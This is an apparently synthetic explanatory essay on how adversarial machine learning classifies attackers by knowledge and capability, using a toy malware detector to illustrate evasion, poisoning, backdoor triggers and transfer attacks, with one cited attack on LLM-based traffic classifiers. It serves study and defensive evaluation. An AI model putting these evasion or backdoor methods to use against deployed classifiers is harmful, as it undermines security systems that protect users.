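# How adversarial machine learning classifies attackers by knowledge, capability and access

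## Basic terms and the first classification of attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past simple filters and leave it readable. Many later papers date the field from 2014, when researchers found that deep networks misclassify slightly altered photographs, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception.

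Anyone who publishes an attack has to specify what the attacker knows about the target, what she can change and how she reaches it. Biggio and Roli sort attackers by knowledge and capability, while Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *SoK*, rank them from weaker to stronger. The FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues (2018) describes attackers on four dimensions, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its own taxonomy in 2025. Before all of these, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed a classification in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. Understanding it requires a few terms.

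### Classifiers and the attacks on them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It works on features, which are measured properties of the input written as numbers. The spam filter SpamBayes has one feature for every word that might occur in an email, and each feature records only whether its word is there. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector has just 54 features, one for the volume of traffic on each link in the network.

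The classifier combines the features into a verdict using its parameters, which are also numbers. A learning algorithm sets these parameters from training data, which consists of examples usually labeled with the right answers. It searches for the parameters that bring the classifier's answers closest to the right ones. The parameters then normally stay fixed while the classifier handles new inputs, though many security systems periodically retrain on new data.

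A malware detector small enough to work out by hand makes this concrete. The detector is invented, weights and all. It checks a phone app for four features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent: the app asks for permission to send text messages (x₁), it downloads more code after installation (x₂), it contains a common advertising library (x₃), it contains a common map library (x₄). The score is

s = 2.0x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.5x₃ − 1.2x₄ − 1.0

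and the detector flags the app as malware when s is above 0. The five numbers in the formula are the parameters. Sixteen different combinations of features are possible, of which the detector flags five and passes eleven. The decision boundary is the line between the two groups, the place where s = 0 and the verdict flips.

The attacker's app has the first two features and neither library, so it is (1,1,0,0) and scores 2.5, and the detector flags it. She can't remove the text messages or the downloads, because the malware doesn't work without them, but she can add libraries that the app never uses. Adding only the advertising library lowers the score to 1.0, and adding only the map library lowers it to 1.3, so the detector still flags the app in either case. Adding both lowers the score to −0.2, and the app passes.

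Her attack is evasion, which means changing an input at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes the training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Suppose the detector's maker retrains on apps that anyone may submit, and she submits many harmless apps that send text messages and download code. If retraining lowers the first two weights to 0.5 and 0.4, her original app scores −0.1 and passes unchanged.

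A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the toy detector, the map library could be the trigger. If an attacker gets enough malware containing that library into the training data with the label "harmless", and the weight on x₄ falls to −3.0 while the others stay the same, no app with the library can score above −0.5. Apps without it get the same scores as before, so a routine test might well miss the change.

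In two further attacks, the attacker seeks information. In model extraction, she recovers a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to her queries. In membership inference, she finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, which matters a good deal if the record is a patient's file and the model is used for diagnosis.

### What a threat model is for

Whether the toy detector is robust against this attacker depends on how many features she may add. If she may add only one, the lowest score she can reach is 1.0, and the detector catches her every time. If she may add two, she can evade it. The detector and the app are the same in both cases, so "robust" has no meaning here until we state the limit.

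A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and a system's security is judged against it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence itself. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either trivially easy or impossible to falsify. An attacker with no limits can refute the claim by flipping bits in the model's weights, or by altering a picture so heavily that it shows something else. But if the defender can answer every successful attack by saying that he never meant that kind of attacker, no attack can refute the claim.

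Once these limits are set, robustness can at least be defined exactly. Carlini and colleagues give the usual definition, which starts with a measure of distance between inputs and a budget ε. For each input, one finds the altered version within distance ε on which the model does worst, then averages those worst losses over all inputs. In the toy detector, the distance is the number of added features, and the attacker's app evades detection with a budget of 2 but not with a budget of 1. For images, the budget is often a cap on the change to any single pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention 8/255 of the brightness range as a typical early figure, and they complain that research on language models almost always leaves the attacker's inputs unbounded.

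A stated threat model also limits which attacks count against a defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size under one distance measure. An attack that keeps its changes small under a different measure may be useful research, but it doesn't break the defence, because the claim didn't cover that measure.

Even when a study states its threat model, it may test the defence against a weak attacker. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, and some defences alter those outputs to make them useless for this purpose. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) re-examines one such defence. Under the original paper's threat model, the defence seemed to work at its higher settings, because students trained on the altered outputs did worse than a model that had never used them.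 But the re-examination finds that the defence's apparent success depends on how fully the attacker uses the capabilities she already has. It cites a result in which students that gave more weight to the more instructive outputs did much better than passive ones, within the same threat model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies this point to classifying studies, with the rule that a study that tests a fixed alteration against a fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence.

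### Influence, violation, specificity

Barreno and colleagues drew up their classification in 2006 with a network intrusion detector in mind. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a fuller version and uses spam filters as the main example. Both versions have three axes.

*Influence* separates causative attacks, in which the attacker has some control over the training data, from exploratory attacks, in which she targets the trained classifier without affecting its training. *Security violation* describes the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets hostile inputs through as false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually blocked legitimate inputs, that the system becomes unusable. *Specificity* ranges from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any input in a broad class will do.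 Barreno and colleagues regard all three axes as spectra, especially specificity, but taking the two ends of each gives eight classes. The table is based on their spam examples from 2010.

| Influence and violation | What the attacker does | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Sends harmless mail full of the words of a coming spam, so that retraining clears them | Gets one particular spam through | Gets any of several variants through |
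| Causative, availability | Sends mail that mixes spam with ordinary words, so that retraining turns the filter against ordinary mail | Blocks one particular message | Blocks much of the normal mail |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguises the spam, for instance with rarer synonyms | Disguises one chosen spam | Tries many and uses whichever passes |
| Exploratory, availability | Forges the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies pour in | Floods one inbox | Floods any of several inboxes |

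Spam filtering illustrates the first row. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" can first send "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same nine words, so a filter that uses only which words are present cannot distinguish them. If the recipient's filter learns that the earlier message is harmless, it will treat the planned spam as harmless too. This works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts.

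The last row is the weakest, because forged sender addresses flood an inbox whether or not a learned filter protects it. Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself are uncommon, and they suspect that an attacker who cannot influence the training data has easier ways to cause a denial of service.

In 2011, Huang and colleagues added a third kind of violation, privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from the learner. Membership inference clearly belongs in this category. Model extraction had fit the earlier scheme poorly. The 2010 survey put Lowd and Meek's method for reverse-engineering a classifier under integrity, on the grounds that the attacker uses it to find a message that the classifier will let through. Backdoors still fit poorly because, although they are causative attacks that violate integrity, no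 axis covers the fact that the bad behaviour appears only when a trigger is present.

Biggio and Roli note that causative and exploratory attacks are now better known as poisoning and evasion. "Exploratory" doesn't match "evasion" exactly, since it also covered probing a classifier just to learn about it.

### Where the attacker's knowledge went

The three axes do not cover what the attacker knows. Suppose two attackers want to get the same app past the toy detector. One has read the formula, so she knows which two libraries to add. The other has no idea which features count. If she can add only two of a hundred possible libraries and picks blindly, her chance of choosing the right pair is 1 in 4,950. Both attacks are still classified as exploratory, integrity and targeted.

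Barreno and colleagues did consider the attacker's knowledge. Their 2010 paper also describes attack and defence as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker chooses a procedure for producing test inputs. In a causative attack, she also chooses a procedure for tampering with the training data. The influence axis determines which of these choices she has, and the other two axes determine which errors harm the defender most. Her procedure for producing test inputs uses the training set and the trained classifier, but how much of either she can see depends on the setting, so her knowledge has to be specified case by case.

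The first classification assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often some or all of the training data. Huang and colleagues make the same assumption, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They also warn that a defender may be too pessimistic if she always plans for an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and the data, and can therefore rebuild the classifier exactly.

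The only attack that Barreno and colleagues analysed mathematically in 2006 assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state, and that she supplies every new point. The detector treats everything inside a sphere of fixed radius as normal, and keeps re-centring the sphere on the average of the points it has accepted. The attacker wants to move the sphere until it covers a chosen point outside it. Her best strategy is to place new points where the line from the centre to her chosen point crosses the sphere's surface, wait for retraining, and repeat. If the detector was first trained on N genuine points, moving the sphere by D times its radius takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. With 1,000 genuine points and a distance of three radii, that is about 19,000. An attacker who knew less would need at least as many points, but how many more can't be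 calculated from this model.

Huang and colleagues came closer to treating the attacker's knowledge as a variable. Their network detector learns what normal traffic looks like, and the attacker adds extra traffic during training so that a later flood goes unnoticed. They tested three attackers: one who knows nothing about the traffic and adds to it at random, one who can see the volume on the link where she enters, and one who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. They admit that the third is impossible and include her to find the limit. The second attacker raised the share of missed floods from 3.67 to 28 percent by adding 10 percent to the average traffic on the links. All three attackers belong to the same class (causative, integrity and targeted) and differ only in what they know.

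The open problems in the 2006 paper included whether all exploratory attacks are trivial for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and which attacks are still possible for an attacker with none. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, observed that assumptions about the attacker's knowledge had "only been qualitatively discussed in previous work". They kept the three older axes, made knowledge a separate heading alongside goal and capability, and proposed specifying what the attacker knows about each component of the system.

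## Biggio and Roli on what the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli turn that proposal into a formula. They write the attacker's knowledge as a vector with four components,

θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X is the set of features, f is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises during training, and w is the trained parameters. They group hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses before training, with w. For the toy detector, D is the collection of labeled apps that its maker trained it on, X is the four features, f is the weighted sum plus the procedure that fits the weights, and w is the five numbers in the formula.

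In Biggio and Roli's framework, the attacker uses this vector, θ, to compute an objective, and picks the changes that score highest on it from those she is able to make. She is optimising against the real detector if she has the true w, and against a guessed version of it if she doesn't.

### The named cases

A hat over a component means that the attacker only has an estimate of it. Biggio and Roli name four cases.

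| Case | Label | Vector | An attacker on the toy detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | White-box | (D, X, f, w) | Has the formula and the maker's training apps |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | Gray-box | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Knows the four features and the weighted sum, and fits her own weights to apps she collected |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | Gray-box | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Knows the four features, and trains some other kind of classifier on her apps |
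| Zero knowledge | Black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Knows that the detector looks for malware in apps, and has to guess the rest |

In both gray-box cases, the attacker gathers data from a source similar to the target's, trains a surrogate model on it and prepares her attack against that model. She may also ask the target to label her data. The vector doesn't include query access, so it is the same for attackers with and without it.

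If each component is either known or estimated, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and twelve of them have no name. Some of the twelve hardly make sense, since parameters are of little use to someone who doesn't know which formula they belong in. Others are common. Anyone who downloads a published model without its training data has (D̂, X, f, w). For evasion, this is as good as perfect knowledge, because attacking a fixed model requires w but not D. For membership inference, the two are very different, because D is what the attacker wants to find out, and perfect knowledge already includes it. Another unnamed combination, (D, X, f, ŵ), occurs when the target's maker used a public dataset and a published recipe. The attacker can then run the training herself and may get parameters very close to w.

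Biggio and Roli allow for these cases, since they say each component can have different settings and name only those they regard as typical. A bigger limitation is that the hat doesn't show how much the attacker knows. An attacker with fifty apps and an attacker with half of the maker's own collection both have D̂. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, by Suciu, Marginean and colleagues, uses four dimensions of knowledge and control to describe weaker attackers of this sort.

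### Why zero knowledge is never zero

By the time Biggio and Roli wrote, several papers had claimed successful attacks that used only the target's answers to queries, without any substantial knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the training data. Biggio and Roli object that an attacker must have some idea of what a classifier measures, because she can change its output only by changing something it measures. Their example is a malware detector that runs each program and monitors its behaviour. Padding a program with code that never executes has no effect on this detector. The toy detector, by contrast, misses a change in behaviour. It checks whether an app asks for permission to send text messages, so malware that asks for the permission but sends fewer messages gets the same score as before.

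Biggio and Roli say much the same about the training data. Anyone who uses a classifier knows what it is for, and if it tells animals apart, its maker must have trained it on pictures of those animals. The attacker doesn't have those pictures, but she can collect similar ones. This is why all four components of the zero-knowledge vector have hats instead of being left blank.

The argument seems right, but it creates a problem for the labels. Only the hat on X separates zero knowledge from the surrogate-learner case, and Biggio and Roli point out that with images the attacker knows the features are the pixels. An attacker who knows nothing else about an image classifier therefore has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), which their scheme labels gray-box, although most people would call her attack black-box. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019), which Biggio and Roli co-wrote,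 uses the same four components, assumes that the attacker knows only X for certain, and calls the setting black-box. Anyone comparing two "black-box" results is therefore better off comparing the vectors.

### Attacking a copy

Suppose the attacker knows that the toy detector takes a weighted sum of the four features, but doesn't know the weights. She collects apps, fits her own weights and gets (2.0, 1.5, −2.7, −0.9), with the same constant of −1.0. Her first two weights are correct, but she greatly overestimates how much the advertising library counts and somewhat underestimates the map library. Her malware, as before, has the first two features and neither library.

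| Libraries added | Score on her copy | Score on the detector | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | Flagged |
| Advertising | −0.2 | 1.0 | Flagged |
| Map | 1.6 | 1.3 | Flagged |
| Both | −1.1 | −0.2 | Passed |

On her copy, adding the advertising library is enough to get the app past the detector, but if she submits it with only that change, the real detector catches it. The copy was still useful for choosing the first library, because the advertising library also lowers the true score most. An attacker with the real formula would also need more than one library, but would know to add the second.

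The table also shows that an attacker with an unreliable copy should use her whole budget. With both libraries, the app passes on her copy by a wide enough margin to make up for the error in her weights. Biggio and Roli recommend this approach for security testing in general. Much of the work on deep networks had looked for the smallest change that causes a mistake, which is a sensible way to study how sensitive a network is. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker has no reason to keep her changes that small, and that a test should let her seek the most confident wrong answer her limits allow. Demontis and colleagues add that such high-confidence attacks are also more likely to transfer.

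Biggio and Roli's surrogate-learner case, a form of limited knowledge, also includes attackers who know the target's algorithm but can't optimise against it. A random forest, for example, takes a vote among many decision trees, so its output moves in jumps, and the usual attack methods need an output that changes smoothly. An attacker with the entire forest on her laptop might still train a smooth surrogate, prepare her attack there and try it on the forest. She would then be classed under limited knowledge despite having perfect knowledge of the target, because the class reflects an attacker's method as well as what she knows. A defender might read that surrogate-learner attacks broke a system like his and wonder whether keeping his algorithm secret would help. If the attackers in the study already knew the algorithm, he can't answer that question from the result.

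### Full knowledge as the worst case

Biggio and Roli recommend testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge because this gives "empirical upper bounds" on the damage an attack can do. Such an attacker can do whatever a less informed one can, so a system that withstands her should withstand the others too.

That holds for the best attack she could make, but an experiment measures only the attack that somebody ran. Biggio and Roli describe a case where this difference misled people. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried hard to evade it. Their most aggressive attack worked on 0.025 percent of malicious files when the classifier was nonlinear. According to Biggio's October 2025 keynote, the same attack succeeded 50 percent of the time against a linear classifier. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that the nonlinear transformation made the classifier robust,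 but they had in effect designed their attack for linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues then evaded nonlinear classifiers as well by following the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's score changes with each feature. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

Gradient masking causes the same mistake in a less obvious way. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. Suppose an attack program uses only the toy detector's verdict, tries one library at a time and keeps any that changes the verdict. Neither library does so alone, so the program keeps nothing and fails. A tester might then call the detector robust, although the app with both libraries still passes.

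This happened with published defences. One used distillation to make the defender's own network harder to evade, but attackers got around it by preparing their inputs on a smoother surrogate. Biggio and Roli also cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), one of a series of papers that broke several recent defences with stronger attacks.

Biggio's keynote reverses the logic of the phrase about upper bounds. A failed attack doesn't show that no successful one exists, so testing by attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. A mathematical proof would give a lower bound, but proofs are feasible only in simple cases. The keynote also mentions that widely used software libraries have contained faulty implementations of a standard attack, so a tester can do everything right and still get a result that overstates robustness.

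The damage measured under perfect knowledge is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. It is an upper bound on the damage less informed attackers can do only if the attack used was close to the best available. In some poisoning experiments by Demontis and colleagues, attacks prepared on a surrogate model did more damage than attacks prepared on the target itself. They explain that a smoother surrogate can guide the search to a better solution when the target's own gradients would leave it stuck at a worse one. A tester with full access to a model should probably run some surrogate attacks as well.

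### Why attacks transfer

All three cases below perfect knowledge rely on transfer, at least when the attacker can't query the target freely. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues offered an early explanation of transfer in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They estimated that the inputs that fool a model fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions, and that the regions of two different models overlap substantially. Demontis and colleagues analyzed what makes an attack transfer well or badly, and their derivation separates the target's contribution from the surrogate's.

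Let ℓ be the target's loss, which is large when the target gets an input wrong, and let ℓ̂ be the surrogate's. For a small change δ to the input, the target's loss rises by about δ · ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The attacker can't see ∇ℓ. She takes the largest step her budget ε allows in the direction of the surrogate's gradient ∇ℓ̂ instead. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the step, the target's loss rises by

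Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos(∇ℓ̂, ∇ℓ)

The length ‖∇ℓ‖ depends only on the target and measures how vulnerable it is to any attacker. The cosine measures how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with the target's. It depends on the attacker's knowledge, and equals 1 when that knowledge is perfect. Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss would change if the attacker had trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. If it would change a lot, her attack may exploit a quirk of the surrogate.

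The gradient of the toy detector's score is just the list of weights. On the two features the attacker can change, the true weights are (−1.5, −1.2) and her estimates are (−2.7, −0.9), which gives a cosine of 0.94. If she could add fractions of libraries, using her copy would reduce the effect of her attack by only about 6 percent. Her attack with the advertising library still failed because her copy was wrong about the size of the effect, and the cosine compares only directions.

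The experiments cover evasion on handwritten digits and Android malware, and poisoning on digits and photographs of faces. The digit data contains only eights and nines. In each of ten repetitions, the target learned from 5,900 images and the surrogate from 5,900 different ones, and the attacker made no queries. Demontis and colleagues trained each kind of classifier twice, with weak and with strong regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model simple and its output smooth.

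The next table shows the share of test digits that one target, a linear support vector machine with weak regularisation, got wrong. Like the toy detector, it uses a weighted sum as its score. Without an attack, it gets 3 percent of the digits wrong.

| Where the attacker prepares the attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the target itself | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| On a surrogate with the same algorithm and settings, trained on other data | 9% | 27% | 83% |
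| On a surrogate with the same algorithm but strong regularisation, trained on other data | 28% | 80% | 100% |

Knowledge of the target helps a great deal at the smallest budget and not at all at the largest, at least compared with an attacker who chooses her surrogate well. So it's hard to say how much weaker a gray-box attacker is without also saying how much she may change. More surprisingly, the second and third rows show that an attacker who knows the target's exact settings and copies them does much worse than one who ignores them and trains a smoother model. Under the vector θ, the first attacker has at least as much knowledge as the second, so we can't use θ to predict which will do more harm.

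The pattern held for the other algorithms. At ε = 2, attacks built on the strongly regularised support vector machine caused an average error of 69 percent across all twelve targets, against 22 percent for the weakly regularised one. With a fifth of the training data, the strongly regularised surrogate still caused an average error of 64 percent. Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model and no query access if she can get a small amount of similar data. Gradient alignment also predicted transfer well, with a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of surrogate-attack error to full-knowledge error.

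Regularisation helps the defender too. At ε = 1, an attacker with full knowledge made the weakly regularised support vector machine misclassify 96 percent of the digits, but the strongly regularised one only 19 percent. Attacks prepared on other models made random forests wrong about half the time at ε = 1, for a reason that has little to do with the attacker's knowledge. In one forest, Demontis and colleagues found a tree that decided between eight and nine by testing whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

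The Android data had about 120,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious apps, and the attacker could only add features to her malware, up to 30 out of 5,000. The main findings held, but the random forests were now much harder to fool, because adding so few features seldom affects every tree. For poisoning, by contrast, the best surrogates were usually those whose regularisation matched the target's, so knowing f and its settings does help the attacker here. On the face data there was no significant difference between simple and complex surrogates, perhaps because the training sets had only 300 images.

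These are small models on two-class problems, and the formula is an approximation for small changes. Demontis and colleagues also warn that complexity can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm. The results don't show whether the same holds for much larger networks.

### Transfer between current models

Recent studies suggest that not knowing the algorithm hinders an attacker far more in some cases than in others. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) tested a basic attack prepared on four convolutional networks at once, which process an image through small local filters. The attack succeeded at least 99 percent of the time on those four networks, but between 32 and 68 percent of the time on four models with transformer designs, which relate distant parts of the image to one another. It succeeded 21 percent of the time against DiffPure,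 a defence that cleans up images before classifying them.

How well an attack transfers between two networks also depends on the direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks prepared on the convolutional network Inception-v3 do significantly worse against a vision transformer than attacks going the other way. The cosine in Demontis and colleagues' formula can't explain this, since the angle between two gradients is the same in both directions. Under their account, one target would have to be more vulnerable or one surrogate more erratic. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* suggests that the two kinds of network extract information differently.

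With other data, not knowing the algorithm barely lowers the attacker's success rate. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) uses three much simpler surrogates to attack large language models that classify network traffic. One surrogate was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, like the toy detector, and passes it through a curve that turns it into a probability. Attacks built with it succeeded 50.5 percent of the time on average over eight combinations of language model and dataset. Those built with XGBoost, a stronger method based on decision trees, succeeded 50.1 percent of the time. The paper says this doesn't prove a mechanism. The result fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that a simple surrogate can be a good one, although the named targets have about eight billion parameters, which is small for a language model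 in 2026.

The evidence for their other recommendation, smooth surrogates, is mixed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares ordinary image models with adversarially trained ones, whose training data included attacked images to make them robust. Attacks prepared on the adversarially trained models transferred better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image models by robustness and found that the more robust ones were not reliably better surrogates. Both results could hold, because using a defended model may help the attacker even if it makes little difference which one she uses. The correlations in the second study also ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so the effect of robustness could depend on the attack.

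All of these percentages depend on the experimenter's choice of surrogate. Papers on new transfer attacks commonly use only one, an undefended ResNet-50 network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that this setup can overestimate how well an attack transfers, because changing the surrogate alone can produce high success rates. Reports of gray-box or black-box results therefore need to name the surrogate, which the symbol f̂ doesn't identify.

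Biggio now presents the knowledge axis much more briefly. In his keynote, the slide that classifies attacks gives it a single line, which separates white-box from black-box attacks and divides black-box attacks by method into query and transfer. The slide doesn't list D, X, f and w. A later slide uses "black-box" for a limited-knowledge attack on an Android malware detector, though that attack would be gray-box in Biggio and Roli's scheme.

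## Biggio and Roli on what the attacker can change

An attacker can know the toy detector's formula and still fail because she can add only one library to her app. The vector θ doesn't include this limit. Biggio and Roli treat it separately, as part of the attacker's capability, which consists of her influence and the limits on her changes.

An attack's influence is causative if the attacker can change both training and test data, and exploratory if she can change only test data. Neither class covers an attacker who can change only the training data, a gap that matters for some backdoors.

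The limits depend on the application. Malware has to keep working after she alters it, and she may be able to add instructions to a program but not remove any. Biggio and Roli put all such limits into one set. The attacker starts with some samples D_c, which are either inputs she wants misclassified or points she plans to slip into the training data. The manipulation set Φ(D_c) contains every version of them that she is able to produce. Her best attack is

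D_c* = arg max A(D_c′, θ), over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

The attacker compares the versions she can produce and picks the one that, given what she knows, seems to score highest on her objective A.

The objective A expresses the attacker's goal. Biggio and Roli keep the older axes of security violation and specificity, and add error specificity, which is whether she wants one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Someone who wants a face recogniser to mistake her for a certain colleague needs a specific error, while someone who only wants to go unrecognised does not. Many papers on deep networks call attacks that seek a specific error "targeted", a word that Barreno and colleagues had already used for attacks on particular inputs.

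Φ limits which apps the attacker can pick from, and her knowledge affects which of them she picks. In the toy detector example, suppose she may add up to two libraries. Φ then contains four apps: the original, one with the advertising library, one with the map library and one with both. She wants the lowest score, so A is −s. If she knows the true weights, she picks the app with both libraries. If she may add only one, Φ no longer contains that app, and the best one left has the advertising library, which doesn't lower the score enough. If she also wrongly believes that the map library counts for more, she picks the app with that library instead.

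### The optimisation for evasion and for poisoning

In evasion, she can work on each input separately. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one, k the true class and f_l the score that the classifier gives to class l. If any wrong answer will do, she solves

maximise: (largest f_l(x′) among the wrong classes l) − f_k(x′)

subject to: d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

The attacker maximises the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the right one, and the classifier makes a mistake once this lead is above 0. If she wants a specific error, she maximises the lead of her chosen class over all the others.

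The distance limit d_max caps the total change, and the box constraint gives each feature a lower and an upper bound. In the toy detector, d counts the added libraries. The box holds x₁ and x₂ at 1, because the malware needs them, and lets x₃ and x₄ range from 0 to 1. For images, the box keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. To model an attacker who can put a sticker on an object but can't repaint the wall behind it, a tester can freeze each of the wall's pixels by setting both bounds to its original value.

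The distance used to limit changes to an image affects what the attack looks like. Biggio and Roli explain that limiting the straight-line distance, or the largest change to any pixel, tends to blur the whole image slightly. Limiting the sum of all the changes produces a few strongly altered pixels, like scattered salt and pepper.

Poisoning is a harder problem because the attacker sees the effect of a poisoned sample only after training. Biggio and Roli write it as one optimisation inside another. In the inner optimisation, the learning algorithm finds the parameters that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. In the outer one, the attacker measures the trained model's error on clean data she has set aside, and adjusts the poison to increase it. If she wants specific errors, she relabels the set-aside data with the wrong answers she wants and adjusts the poison until the model gives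 them.

The attacker has to keep retraining the model as she adjusts the poisoned samples, so poisoning is much slower to compute than evasion. For simple models, she can work out which way to adjust the samples by replacing the training problem with equations that its solution must satisfy. That doesn't work well for deep networks, so Biggio, Roli and colleagues developed a method that runs the training procedure in reverse to find how each poisoned sample affected the result.

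### Security evaluation curves

The outcome depends so heavily on Φ that Biggio and Roli want testers to repeat each attack with larger and larger limits and plot the results as a "security evaluation curve". The next table gives this curve for the attacker's app against the toy detector and against a second invented detector, which is identical except that both libraries have a weight of −0.9.

| Features she may add | Lowest score on the original detector | Lowest score on the second detector |
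|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Unlike the original detector, the second withstands an attacker with a budget of two, but it makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking. The original gives a harmless messaging app with the advertising library, (1,0,1,0), a score of −0.5 and passes it, while the second gives it 0.1 and flags it. Biggio and Roli illustrate the same choice with two hypothetical classifiers. The one that is more accurate on clean data loses accuracy faster as the attacks get stronger, so someone who expects attacks but compares the two only on clean data would pick the wrong one.

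A real curve covers many inputs and usually shows accuracy instead of a score. One of Biggio and Roli's examples is the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergents. They tested a defence that rejects any image whose features are too far from those of the training images. The defence helped only against small changes. With larger ones, the attacked image had the same features as a genuine image of the class the attacker wanted, though to a person it still looked nothing like that object.

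A defender also learns more from a curve than from the average size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. Even if that average is 5, the classifier may misclassify many inputs after a change of size 2.

Curves can also expose a faulty test. An attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones, so accuracy should never go up as the budget grows. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the term "hardness inversion" for results where a defence does better against a strictly stronger attacker. They mention papers that report more robustness to white-box attacks than to black-box ones, and take this as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete, for example because the attack program got stuck.

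### Whether real attackers have a distance budget

Gilmer and colleagues have a more basic objection to the horizontal axis of these curves. They found that well over fifty papers on defending image classifiers used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it by a distance of at most ε. They asked which real attacker has to work under such rules, and sorted attackers by the inputs they may submit.

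| Class | What the attacker may submit | An example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that no human can tell | They found no compelling one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a human | A banned visitor in disguise, passing both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
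| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises, malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped, so the pirate has no reason to keep her changes small. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which is easier than designing a subtle pattern of stickers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, malware authors care about the defender's features only when it helps them. In the toy detector example, the malware needs its text messages and downloads, but its author could also add both libraries. The example sets a limit of one or two only to make the arithmetic interesting.

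Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under all the usual distances. Two altered images can be equally far from the original even though one looks almost the same and the other is obviously damaged.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits by Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. Its makers had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone but changed the rest of the background without any limit, and the classifier got every image wrong. They also drew a single line across each image at a random angle. This attack required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause a mistake. By the rule of Carlini and colleagues,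 neither attack breaks the defence, because its makers didn't claim that it would withstand such changes. But an attacker who only needs the digit to stay readable has no reason to stay within the limits of their claim.

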